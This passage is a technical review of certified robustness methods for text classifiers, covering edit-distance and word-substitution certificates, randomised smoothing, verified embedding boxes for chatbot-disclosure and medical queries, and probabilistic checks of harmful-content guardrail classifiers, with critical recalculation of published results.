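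The volume of these boxes is of little use. A word without substitutes contributes a single point, which makes the volume of the whole region zero. The number of dimensions also grows with the length of the text. With 300 numbers per word, ten words need 3,000 dimensions and eleven need 3,300, so reviews of different lengths have volumes in different units, even within the same dataset.

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, explain why boxes fail when any character may change. For a text of 100 characters and an alphabet of 30, replacing one character gives 100 · 29 = 2,900 other texts. A box around all of them must allow every character at every position, because the replacement could be anywhere. But a box cannot limit how many positions change at once, so it contains all 30¹⁰⁰ texts of that length, including those of other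 classes. No verifier can therefore prove that the classifier gives the same label throughout the box.

In 2019, Huang and colleagues avoided this problem for replacements of characters by their keyboard neighbours. They drew the box later in the network, after the layer that combines the positions. Their method has to run the first layers once for every altered text. According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, this can mean tens of thousands of runs for a long text and a large alphabet.

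### Counting changed words and characters

The Hamming distance between two texts of equal length is the number of positions at which their words differ. TextVerifier (Sun and Ruan, 2023) is one method that uses this distance to measure robustness. Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe its results as probable upper and lower bounds on the certified radius under word substitutions. A radius of 2 would mean that changing any two words, within the permitted substitutions, does not change the class.

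Unlike Hamming distance, Levenshtein distance allows for missing or additional words, because it is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. "Robot" and "robt" are at distance 1, while "robot" and "rboot" are at distance 2, since swapping two letters takes two edits.

LipsLev, the method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, certifies this distance with a Lipschitz constant G, the most that one edit can change the classifier's margin. If the margin for a text is g, then after k edits it is at least g − kG. The certified radius is therefore g/G, rounded down. If g/G is a whole number, the last edit could reduce the margin to exactly zero, so a strict certificate's radius is one edit smaller. With more than two classes, the certified radius is the smallest of the radii computed against each competing class.

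The method applies to convolutional networks, which slide a small window of weights along the text. It finds G by multiplying three kinds of factor:

- For the embedding, the factor is the length of the longest character vector or the largest distance between two character vectors, whichever is greater. An insertion or deletion adds or removes one vector, and a replacement exchanges one for another.
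- Each convolutional layer contributes the sum of the sizes of the weight matrices in its window.
- The last layer contributes the size of the difference between the two classes' weights.

For example, factors of 2, 1.2 and 0.5 give a G of 1.2, so a text with a margin of 2.5 has a certified radius of 2. Multiplying all character vectors by c multiplies the first factor by c, but dividing the next layer's weights by c cancels this. The certificate therefore does not depend on the embedding's scale, even though the calculation uses vectors.

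On AG-News, a collection of news texts sorted by topic, LipsLev reaches a verified accuracy of 38.80% at distance 1 and 13.93% at distance 2. Verified accuracy is the share of test texts that the network classifies correctly and for which the method proves that no change within that distance alters the class. One edit to a text of 100 characters from an alphabet of 30 can give almost 6,000 different texts, and two edits can give more than ten million. Over 60% of the test texts have no certificate for even a single edit, but some of these may still be robust, because multiplying the worst cases of all the layers can greatly overestimate G.

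In return, the method needs only one run of the network per text and is four to seven orders of magnitude faster than the earlier methods in the comparison. The guarantee also covers every step from the input characters to the predicted class, including the embedding.

### Randomised smoothing for text

Large language models have too many parameters for this kind of analysis, and users often cannot see the parameters. Randomised smoothing requires only the model's outputs. For text, it adds noise by randomly changing words, and the certificate states how many words an attacker can change without changing the prediction.

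*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) works in four steps. A language model first ranks the words of the input by importance and discards all but a fixed number. The method then repeatedly masks some of the remaining words at random and fills the gaps with synonyms. Next, it groups the resulting texts by meaning and keeps only the largest group. Finally, the language model classifies the texts in this group, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

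The certificate depends on how likely it is that a random selection of words includes a changed one. If the program leaves s of n words unmasked and an attacker has changed d of the n, that probability is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. For n = 20 and s = 5, Δ is 0.25 for one changed word, 0.45 for two and 0.60 for three. Wang and colleagues multiply Δ by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which they call semantic recovery stability and which is meant to reflect that replacing words with synonyms preserves much of the meaning. With two classes, the certificate holds if the winning class's share of the vote, minus γΔ, stays above one half.

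Suppose that share is at least 96%. The certified radius is then 2 words with γ = 1, but 7 with γ = 0.5. The certification algorithm takes γ as an input, so the result is only as reliable as the justification for the chosen value. The grouping step is also worth checking, because Wang and colleagues state the bound on how far the vote can shift for all random selections, while the algorithm counts votes only in the largest group, and changing a word could change which group is largest.

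The radius refers to the shortened text. If the program reduces a question from 30 words to 10, a radius of 2 covers changes to two of those 10 words. Changing a discarded word can also matter, because it may alter the ranking and therefore which words remain.

Smoothing certificates take a lot of computation because they require many samples. The smoothing studies on text that Casadio and colleagues surveyed used between 5,000 and 30,050 samples and permitted a probability of error between 0.1% and 5%.

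### Why these certificates have no volume

A certificate with a radius of k edits or k words covers a finite set of texts. An embedding maps these texts to finitely many points, which have zero volume. One could measure the volume of a box drawn around the points, but that volume would depend on the embedding, and the certificate would not cover most of the box's interior.

A verified box in embedding space can sometimes provide a certificate stated in words. If the box contains the embeddings of all texts within one edit of a question, the system has a certificate at distance 1 for that question. For a short question, there are only a few thousand such texts, so a program can embed and check each one. If even one typing error produces a text whose embedding falls outside the box, the box does not give this certificate, however large it is.

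One can compare all these methods on a shared list of test sentences. Each method computes certificates for the same reference questions, and one checks whether any certificate guarantees the right class for each test sentence. Checking a box requires embedding the sentence and comparing its coordinates with the bounds, while checking a radius requires counting the edits or changed words between the sentence and the nearest reference questions.

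The table does this for five variants of "Are you a robot?", assuming certificates for two character edits and for one changed word.

| Variant | Character edits | Changed words | Covered by edit radius 2 | Covered by word radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are you a robt? | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Are you a rboot? | 2 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Are you robot? | 2 | different length | yes | no |
| Are you a machine? | 7 | 1 | no | yes |
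| Am I speaking with a person? | at least 12 | different length | no | no |

Both certificates cover three of the five variants, but not the same three. A synonym list would cover only "Are you a machine?", and only if it lists "machine" as a substitute for "robot". A verified box could cover any of the five, including the last if the embedding places it close enough to the others.

The result depends on which variants are on the list. Typing errors favour edit distance and free rephrasings favour sentence embeddings, so a fair comparison would report each kind of variant separately. It would also need to test on sentences that were not used to build the boxes or choose the synonyms, and to state which guarantees are proven and which hold only with a certain probability.

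## Whether the verified region contains the right sentences

Counting the test sentences inside a verified region is useful only if they belong to the class the proof is about. The proof guarantees the classifier's answer at every point in the region, but not the meaning of the sentences embedded there.

In an example from Casadio and colleagues, a user writes "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", and the chatbot Vicuna rephrases this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The second sentence no longer asks whether the listener is human. If a verified box contains both sentences, the proof guarantees that the classifier will wrongly treat the second as a question about identity.

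The harm from a wrong sentence inside the region depends on what the region is for. If the region marks sentences that a filter should catch, the wrong sentence causes a false alarm, and the chatbot discloses that it is a machine without being asked. If the region marks sentences as safe, a dangerous sentence inside it is provably classified as safe and gets through.

### Two causes

The embedding may place sentences of different classes close together. "Are you a liar?" shares most of its words with "Are you a robot?", so a box around variants of the robot question may also contain the liar question, even if every variant is faithful. A better embedding or a smaller box could fix this.

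The other possible cause is a variant whose meaning differs from that of the original sentence. The program draws the box around all the variants it receives, so the box will include a sentence like the one about taking pleasure in conversation, however good the embedding is. Removing such variants before drawing the box fixes this problem.

The shape of the box can make either problem worse, because a box also encloses space with no variant nearby, where a sentence of the other class may lie.

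### Measuring the error

Casadio and colleagues propose a measure that they call embedding error (earlier versions of the paper call it falsifiability). For regions S₁, …, Sₗ meant for one class and a finite set V of embedded sentences from other classes,

embedding error = number of regions that contain at least one point of V / l.

They also measure false positives as the share of points in V that lie in at least one region. This share can differ widely from the embedding error. If one box out of 1,000 contains 50 of 100 negative sentences and the others contain none, the embedding error is 0.1% and the share of false positives is 50%.

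The test used the boxes built from up to 16 variants per sentence. For V, the researchers generated variants of the negative sentences in the same way, 40,270 for the robot dataset and 12,709 for the medical one. The table shows the robot results with the verifier Marabou. The table's last column is calculated from the others.

| Embedding and training | Verifiability | Boxes with an error | Embedding error | False positives | Errors per proved box |
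|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT, ordinary | 2.56% | 1 | 0.03% | 27 | 1.1% |
| Sentence-BERT, adversarial | 15.92% | 1 | 0.03% | 72 | 0.2% |
| Sentence-BERT, adversarial, filtered variants | 21.89% | 3 | 0.09% | 101 | 0.4% |
| S-GPT 1.3 billion, ordinary | 0.34% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| S-GPT 1.3 billion, adversarial | 11.27% | 2 | 0.06% | 27 | 0.5% |
| S-GPT 2.7 billion, ordinary | 0.35% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
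| S-GPT 2.7 billion, adversarial | 11.63% | 1 | 0.03% | 18 | 0.3% |

On the medical dataset, every count was zero. Casadio and colleagues report five non-zero results in twelve experiments, although their table has fourteen rows. They conclude that the problem exists but is not severe, and that a developer could remove the few affected boxes.

The published percentages seem too low. They divide the error counts by all 3,400 boxes, but the counts change with the classifier, so they probably cover only proved boxes, as this experiment's coverage figures do. Among proved boxes, errors are 5 to 40 times as frequent as the published percentages indicate, though still rare.

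The single faulty box in the second row contains 72 negative variants. No sentence has more than 16 variants, so these come from at least five sentences. Removing this box would eliminate every false positive found in that test.

The zeros for the medical dataset are weaker evidence than they appear, because the 12,709 variants come from only about 1,050 queries. If these were a random sample of non-medical queries, the result would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with about 0.3% of such queries having a variant in a verified box. The medical test is also easier than the robot test, because non-medical queries rarely resemble medical ones, while many negative robot sentences copy the wording of positive ones.

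With filtered variants, the proved boxes contain 9,530 positive variants and 101 negative ones, a precision of 99%, compared with 83% for the classifier alone on altered sentences. But the boxes contain only 22% of the positive variants, while the classifier recognises 94%. The comparison also favours the boxes, because many of the positive variants probably helped to shape them. Casadio and colleagues suggest using the two together, so that the classifier can catch questions that fall outside every box.

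### Errors in the labels

Some of the errors may have causes other than the embedding. Casadio and colleagues list three negative sentences whose variants ended up in verified boxes. Two of these were "Are you a chump?", which was changed to "You a chump", and "Are you a liar", which was changed to "You a liar". Both are real errors, since neither is a question about being a robot.

The third sentence asks whether emotions in computers would make the listener "a computer or an actual human", and its variant is "if a computer can feel, does that make it a machine or a person". The dataset labels the original as negative, although it seems to ask what the listener is. Two people who checked the pair judged that the variant has a different label from the original. If their judgment and the dataset's label are both correct, the variant is positive and belongs in the box.

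The negative training sentences also include "are robot you you a", labelled negative because it is ungrammatical. Repeating and reordering the words of "are you a robot" can produce the same string. The program would then treat it as a positive variant, and no embedding can separate identical sentences with different labels.

### What people thought of the variants

To find out how often a change alters the meaning, Casadio and colleagues had two annotators rate 290 pairs of an original and a variant, 160 from the robot dataset and 130 from the medical one. Each dataset's pairs included 50 Vicuna rephrasings and ten pairs for each kind of character-level and word-level change. The annotators rated how similar the meanings were, whether the variant was grammatical and whether it kept its label. The table shows how many variants each annotator judged to have clearly kept their label.

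| Variants | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, character-level and word-level | 88% | 85% |
| Robot, Vicuna | 78% | 70% |
| Medical, character-level and word-level | 90% | 98% |
| Medical, Vicuna | 88% | 74% |

The annotators often disagreed about which variants had lost their label. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 for identical ratings and near 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.29 for this question. Casadio and colleagues consider this level of agreement unsatisfactory and attribute it partly to the robot dataset, where it is often unclear whether a sentence calls for disclosure.

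Even a modest share of bad variants affects many boxes. The robot dataset has about four usable Vicuna rephrasings per positive sentence. If each independently has a 78% chance of keeping its label, 63% of the boxes contain at least one rephrasing that has lost it. If the chance is 70%, the share of boxes rises to 76%. The true share of bad variants is uncertain because the sample was small and the annotators disagreed, but it is hard to reconcile with an embedding error of 0.09%.

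The two results measure different things. The set V contains only variants of negative sentences. If Vicuna turns a positive sentence into a negative one, the experiment still counts it as positive, so its presence in a verified box raises generalisability instead of embedding error. This applies to the sentence about taking pleasure in conversation. Casadio and colleagues say that embedding error captures both causes, but as they compute it, a bad variant raises embedding error only if it stretches the box far enough to include a variant of a negative sentence. Measuring the second cause directly would require relabelling the positive variants by hand.

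A variant can also change the meaning of the original sentence without changing its class. Vicuna rephrased "What are your chances of dying in your sleep?" as "Do you have a good chance of kicking the bucket while snoozing?", which turns a general question into a personal one. It added a claim about low blood sugar to a question about headaches, and it turned "Hair loss!" into "Baldness is upon thee!" The first two remain medical queries, so their certificate is still correct. Such changes would matter more with finer classes, for instance ones based on how dangerous the complaint is.

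### Filtering the variants

Since nobody can read every variant, the researchers also tried an automatic filter that keeps a variant only if its embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the original's. With Sentence-BERT, the filter removed 13% of the positive robot variants and 4% of the medical ones, and rephrasings were the most likely to be removed.

The cosine threshold of 0.6 is lenient. For two vectors of length 1, it corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees and a distance of 0.89, which is more than the longest diagonal of a 30-dimensional cube with ε = 0.05. The filter also relies on the embedding whose quality is in doubt, so it keeps a sentence whose meaning has changed if the embedding places it close to the original, and removes a faithful rephrasing if the embedding places it far away.

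The filter kept about 99% of the word-level variants in three of the four groups but only about 12.5% in the fourth, the negative robot sentences. That low figure was nearly the same for all three embeddings, and Casadio and colleagues do not comment on it. It looks like a mistake; the program may have compared these variants with the wrong originals. A mistake here would not directly affect the test for embedding error, which used all the negative variants without filtering.

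Removing outlying variants reduced the volume of the boxes by "several orders of magnitude". In 30 dimensions, a reduction of three orders of magnitude would shorten each side by about 21%, and a reduction of six would shorten it by about 37%. The next table shows what else changed for Sentence-BERT, the only embedding with published results for adversarial training both before and after filtering.

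| Measure | Robot, before | Robot, after | Medical, before | Medical, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | 15.92% | 21.89% | 70.61% | 73.47% |
| Variants in proved boxes | 19.00% | 21.65% | 70.05% | 70.60% |
| Boxes with an error | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

An increase in the number of proved boxes can explain why coverage rose while the boxes shrank. Only proved boxes count towards coverage here, and Marabou proved 37% more of them on the robot dataset. The number of covered variants rose by only 14%, so the average proved box contributes less coverage than before. The researchers were surprised by the rise in coverage and suggest a more complicated explanation, that the boxes had become more precise.

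Filtering changed both the boxes and the network, since adversarial training used the filtered boxes. Separating the two effects would require running the verifier on the filtered and unfiltered boxes for each network.

A second automatic check, ROUGE-N, counts the sequences of N words that two sentences share and divides by the total number of such sequences in the variant (precision) or in the original (recall). For the original "Are you a robot?" and the variant "You a robot", ROUGE-1 precision is 3/3 and recall is 3/4. ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of words, gives 2/2 and 2/3. Synonyms and changes in word order can lower these scores even when the meaning stays the same, and a sentence with a different meaning can still score high. For example, "Are you a liar?" shares three of its four words with the original.

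These scores cannot support Casadio and colleagues' inference that the cosine filter mainly removes variants shorter than the original. For Vicuna's rephrasings of robot questions, the paper reports an average ROUGE-1 recall of 0.281 before filtering and 0.635 after. But the filter kept 67% of these sentences, so even if all the removed ones had scored zero, the average before filtering would have been at least 0.67 · 0.635, or about 0.43. The two averages must come from different calculations or different sets of sentences.

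### Do larger regions contain more errors?

Enlarging a region never removes a wrong sentence from it, so embedding error, like coverage, can only rise or stay the same.

The verifier cannot prove a box that contains a negative sentence if the classifier labels that sentence correctly, so any negative sentence in a proved box is one the classifier also mislabels. Adversarial training can add such errors because it trains the network to answer positive throughout the box, including at any negative sentence inside. With both S-GPT embeddings, these errors appeared only after adversarial training, although the verifier also proved over 30 times as many boxes then.

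The published counts do not establish how strongly error depends on size. The smaller, filtered boxes had three errors and the larger, unfiltered ones had one, but with so few errors the difference may be due to chance. The S-GPT boxes have volumes more than 50 orders of magnitude larger and no more errors, but their volumes are in a different unit. Casadio and colleagues report no embedding error for the ε-cubes, the clusters or the shrunk box, which differ much more in size within a single space.

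A developer could test whether the boxes contain the right sentences without using a verifier. They could scale every box about its centre by a factor t and plot the number of positive and negative test sentences inside as t increases. They could then stop enlarging the boxes where the negative count starts to rise.

### Boxes in the last layer of a guardrail

Larger-scale evidence comes from guardrail classifiers, which screen messages to and from a language model for harmful content. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three of them, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They define regions in the last hidden layer, where the transformer produces a vector x just before the final decision. The classifier computes a linear score z = w·x + b from this vector, converts it to a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and flags the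 message if that number is above a threshold τ.

The sigmoid always increases with z, so the worst-corner formula for linear scores determines exactly whether each box is verified. Verification needs no SMT solver or branch and bound, even for the 8-billion-parameter model, because the proof starts from the transformer's output.

The researchers took 10,000 harmful records from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated hate speech, and computed the vector for each. They drew one rotated box around all the vectors and, in a second version, one around each cluster. They used two thresholds. The optimal threshold best balances catching harmful records and sparing benign ones. The pessimistic threshold is the lowest score among 100 harmful test records, so the classifier catches all of them.

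Every combination of classifier, box version and threshold failed, because some point inside a box scored below the threshold. For the clusters, Kezins and colleagues report one result per combination, so at least one box failed each time, but others may have passed.

Such a failure does not mean that a harmful message can get through, because the point that causes it may not correspond to any text. Vectors in this space compress entire texts, and the researchers state that nobody can turn the point back into a prompt. In a box with 4,096 dimensions (the size of Llama's hidden layer), equal sides and equal weights, the worst corner's score is below the centre's by about 110 times the typical difference between a random point's score and the centre's. A box can therefore fail even if nearly all of its volume is on the right side of the decision boundary.

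However, the researchers also ran the classifiers on the 10,000 records and found texts they misclassified. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, far below every threshold. A single box around all the records has to contain the misclassified ones, so the formal result for the single boxes is unsurprising, and ordinary testing had already found the fault in actual text.

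The boxes also contained many benign records. Kezins and colleagues built the boxes from 9,900 harmful records and tested them on 100 other harmful records and 100 benign ones. The single box for GPT-2 contained 83% of the harmful test records, with a precision of 56%. By the usual definition of precision, the box also contained about 65 of the 100 benign records. The paper describes precision as the share of benign records outside the box, which would put 44 inside. Either way, a classifier that passed verification on this box would necessarily flag around half of the benign records.

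Splitting the GPT-2 box into clusters raised precision to about 65% and reduced the share of harmful records inside to about 61%, which is consistent with larger regions containing more errors. With Llama, clustering lowered precision from 89% to 64% and raised coverage only from 23% to at most 28%. Each cluster's box has its own rotation, so it need not lie inside the single box.

The researchers attribute Llama's low coverage to harmful messages being widely dispersed in its hidden layer. The number of dimensions explains much of the low coverage. A new record falls outside the range of 9,900 others on a given axis only if its value is the smallest or largest of the 9,901, which has a probability of 2/9,901. If the axes were independent, a new record would have an 86% chance of falling inside the box for the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 axes, and a 44% chance for Llama, which has 4,096.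 The measured shares were 83% for GPT-2 and 23% for Llama.

### Probability in place of volume

Because a box fails if any one of its corners does, Kezins and colleagues also try a graded measure. They fit a Gaussian mixture, a blend of K bell-shaped clouds, to the 10,000 vectors. Cloud c has a weight π_c, a centre μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ_c, which records how far it spreads in each direction. The measure is the probability that a random point from this mixture scores above the threshold.

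A linear score turns each cloud into a one-dimensional normal distribution with mean w·μ_c + b and variance wᵀΣ_c w. The threshold τ corresponds to the score ln(τ/(1 − τ)). With Φ as the normal distribution function, the probability is

P = sum over c of π_c · [1 − Φ((ln(τ/(1 − τ)) − w·μ_c − b) / √(wᵀΣ_c w))].

A single cloud is centred at (0.4, 0.1), with a standard deviation of 0.2 on each axis and no correlation. For the score 2x₁ − x₂, its mean is 0.7 and its variance is 4 · 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.2. If τ is 0.5, which corresponds to a score of 0, then P = Φ(0.7/0.447), or about 94%. A box that extends two standard deviations from the centre cannot be verified, because its worst corner has a score of −0.5. P is still high because few points in the cloud lie near that corner.

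The next table shows the results, along with each classifier's performance on the 200 test records.

| Classifier | P, optimal threshold | Harmful records flagged | P, pessimistic threshold | Benign records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 85% | 98% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 100% | 80% | 3% |
| BERT | 55% | 86% | 100% | 59% |

The third column is for the optimal threshold and the last for the pessimistic one. For Llama, the two thresholds are the same.

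Unlike volume, P gives more weight to the parts of the space where harmful messages are common. It also doesn't depend on the scale of the vectors, and it has the same meaning in 768 dimensions as in 4,096.

P depends on how well the mixture fits. BERT's P of 55% is far below the 86% of harmful records that it caught in the test. Its two values of P together imply that the fitted scores cluster tightly around about 0.5, very close to the optimal threshold of 0.48. P is low because a single symmetric distribution centred there puts nearly half of its probability below the threshold. If most real scores are slightly above 0.48 and a few are far below, the classifier does better than P indicates. Counting how many of the 10,000 records score above the threshold would settle this, but the researchers publish only the lowest scores.

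The comparison between classifiers is also uneven because their mixtures differ. GPT-2 has three clouds and BERT has one, all with full covariance matrices. Llama has three clouds that ignore correlations between axes, since 10,000 records are too few to estimate a full matrix in 4,096 dimensions. If two axes have equal weights and variances and a correlation of 0.9, the true variance of the score is almost twice what such a cloud gives. Fitting a curve directly to the 10,000 scores would avoid the problem, because the decision depends only on the score.

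P doesn't guarantee anything about a particular message. When P is 90%, a tenth of the modelled probability is on the wrong side, and an attacker will look for those cases instead of drawing messages at random. It also doesn't guarantee anything about future users. The researchers point out that P does not cover kinds of harm absent from the records, such as help with self-harm.

Like verified volume, P increases when a classifier flags too much. Lowering the threshold raised BERT's P from 55% to 100%, but BERT then flagged 59 of the 100 benign records. A classifier that flags every input would also score 100%.

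A mixture could also be combined with proofs by fitting it to embedded positive sentences and computing how much of its probability lies inside the verified boxes, where every point has a guarantee. If a cloud has no correlations along the axes of a box, its probability inside that box is a product of one-dimensional normal probabilities. A second mixture, fitted to negative sentences, would give an estimate of how often the same boxes certify the wrong answer.
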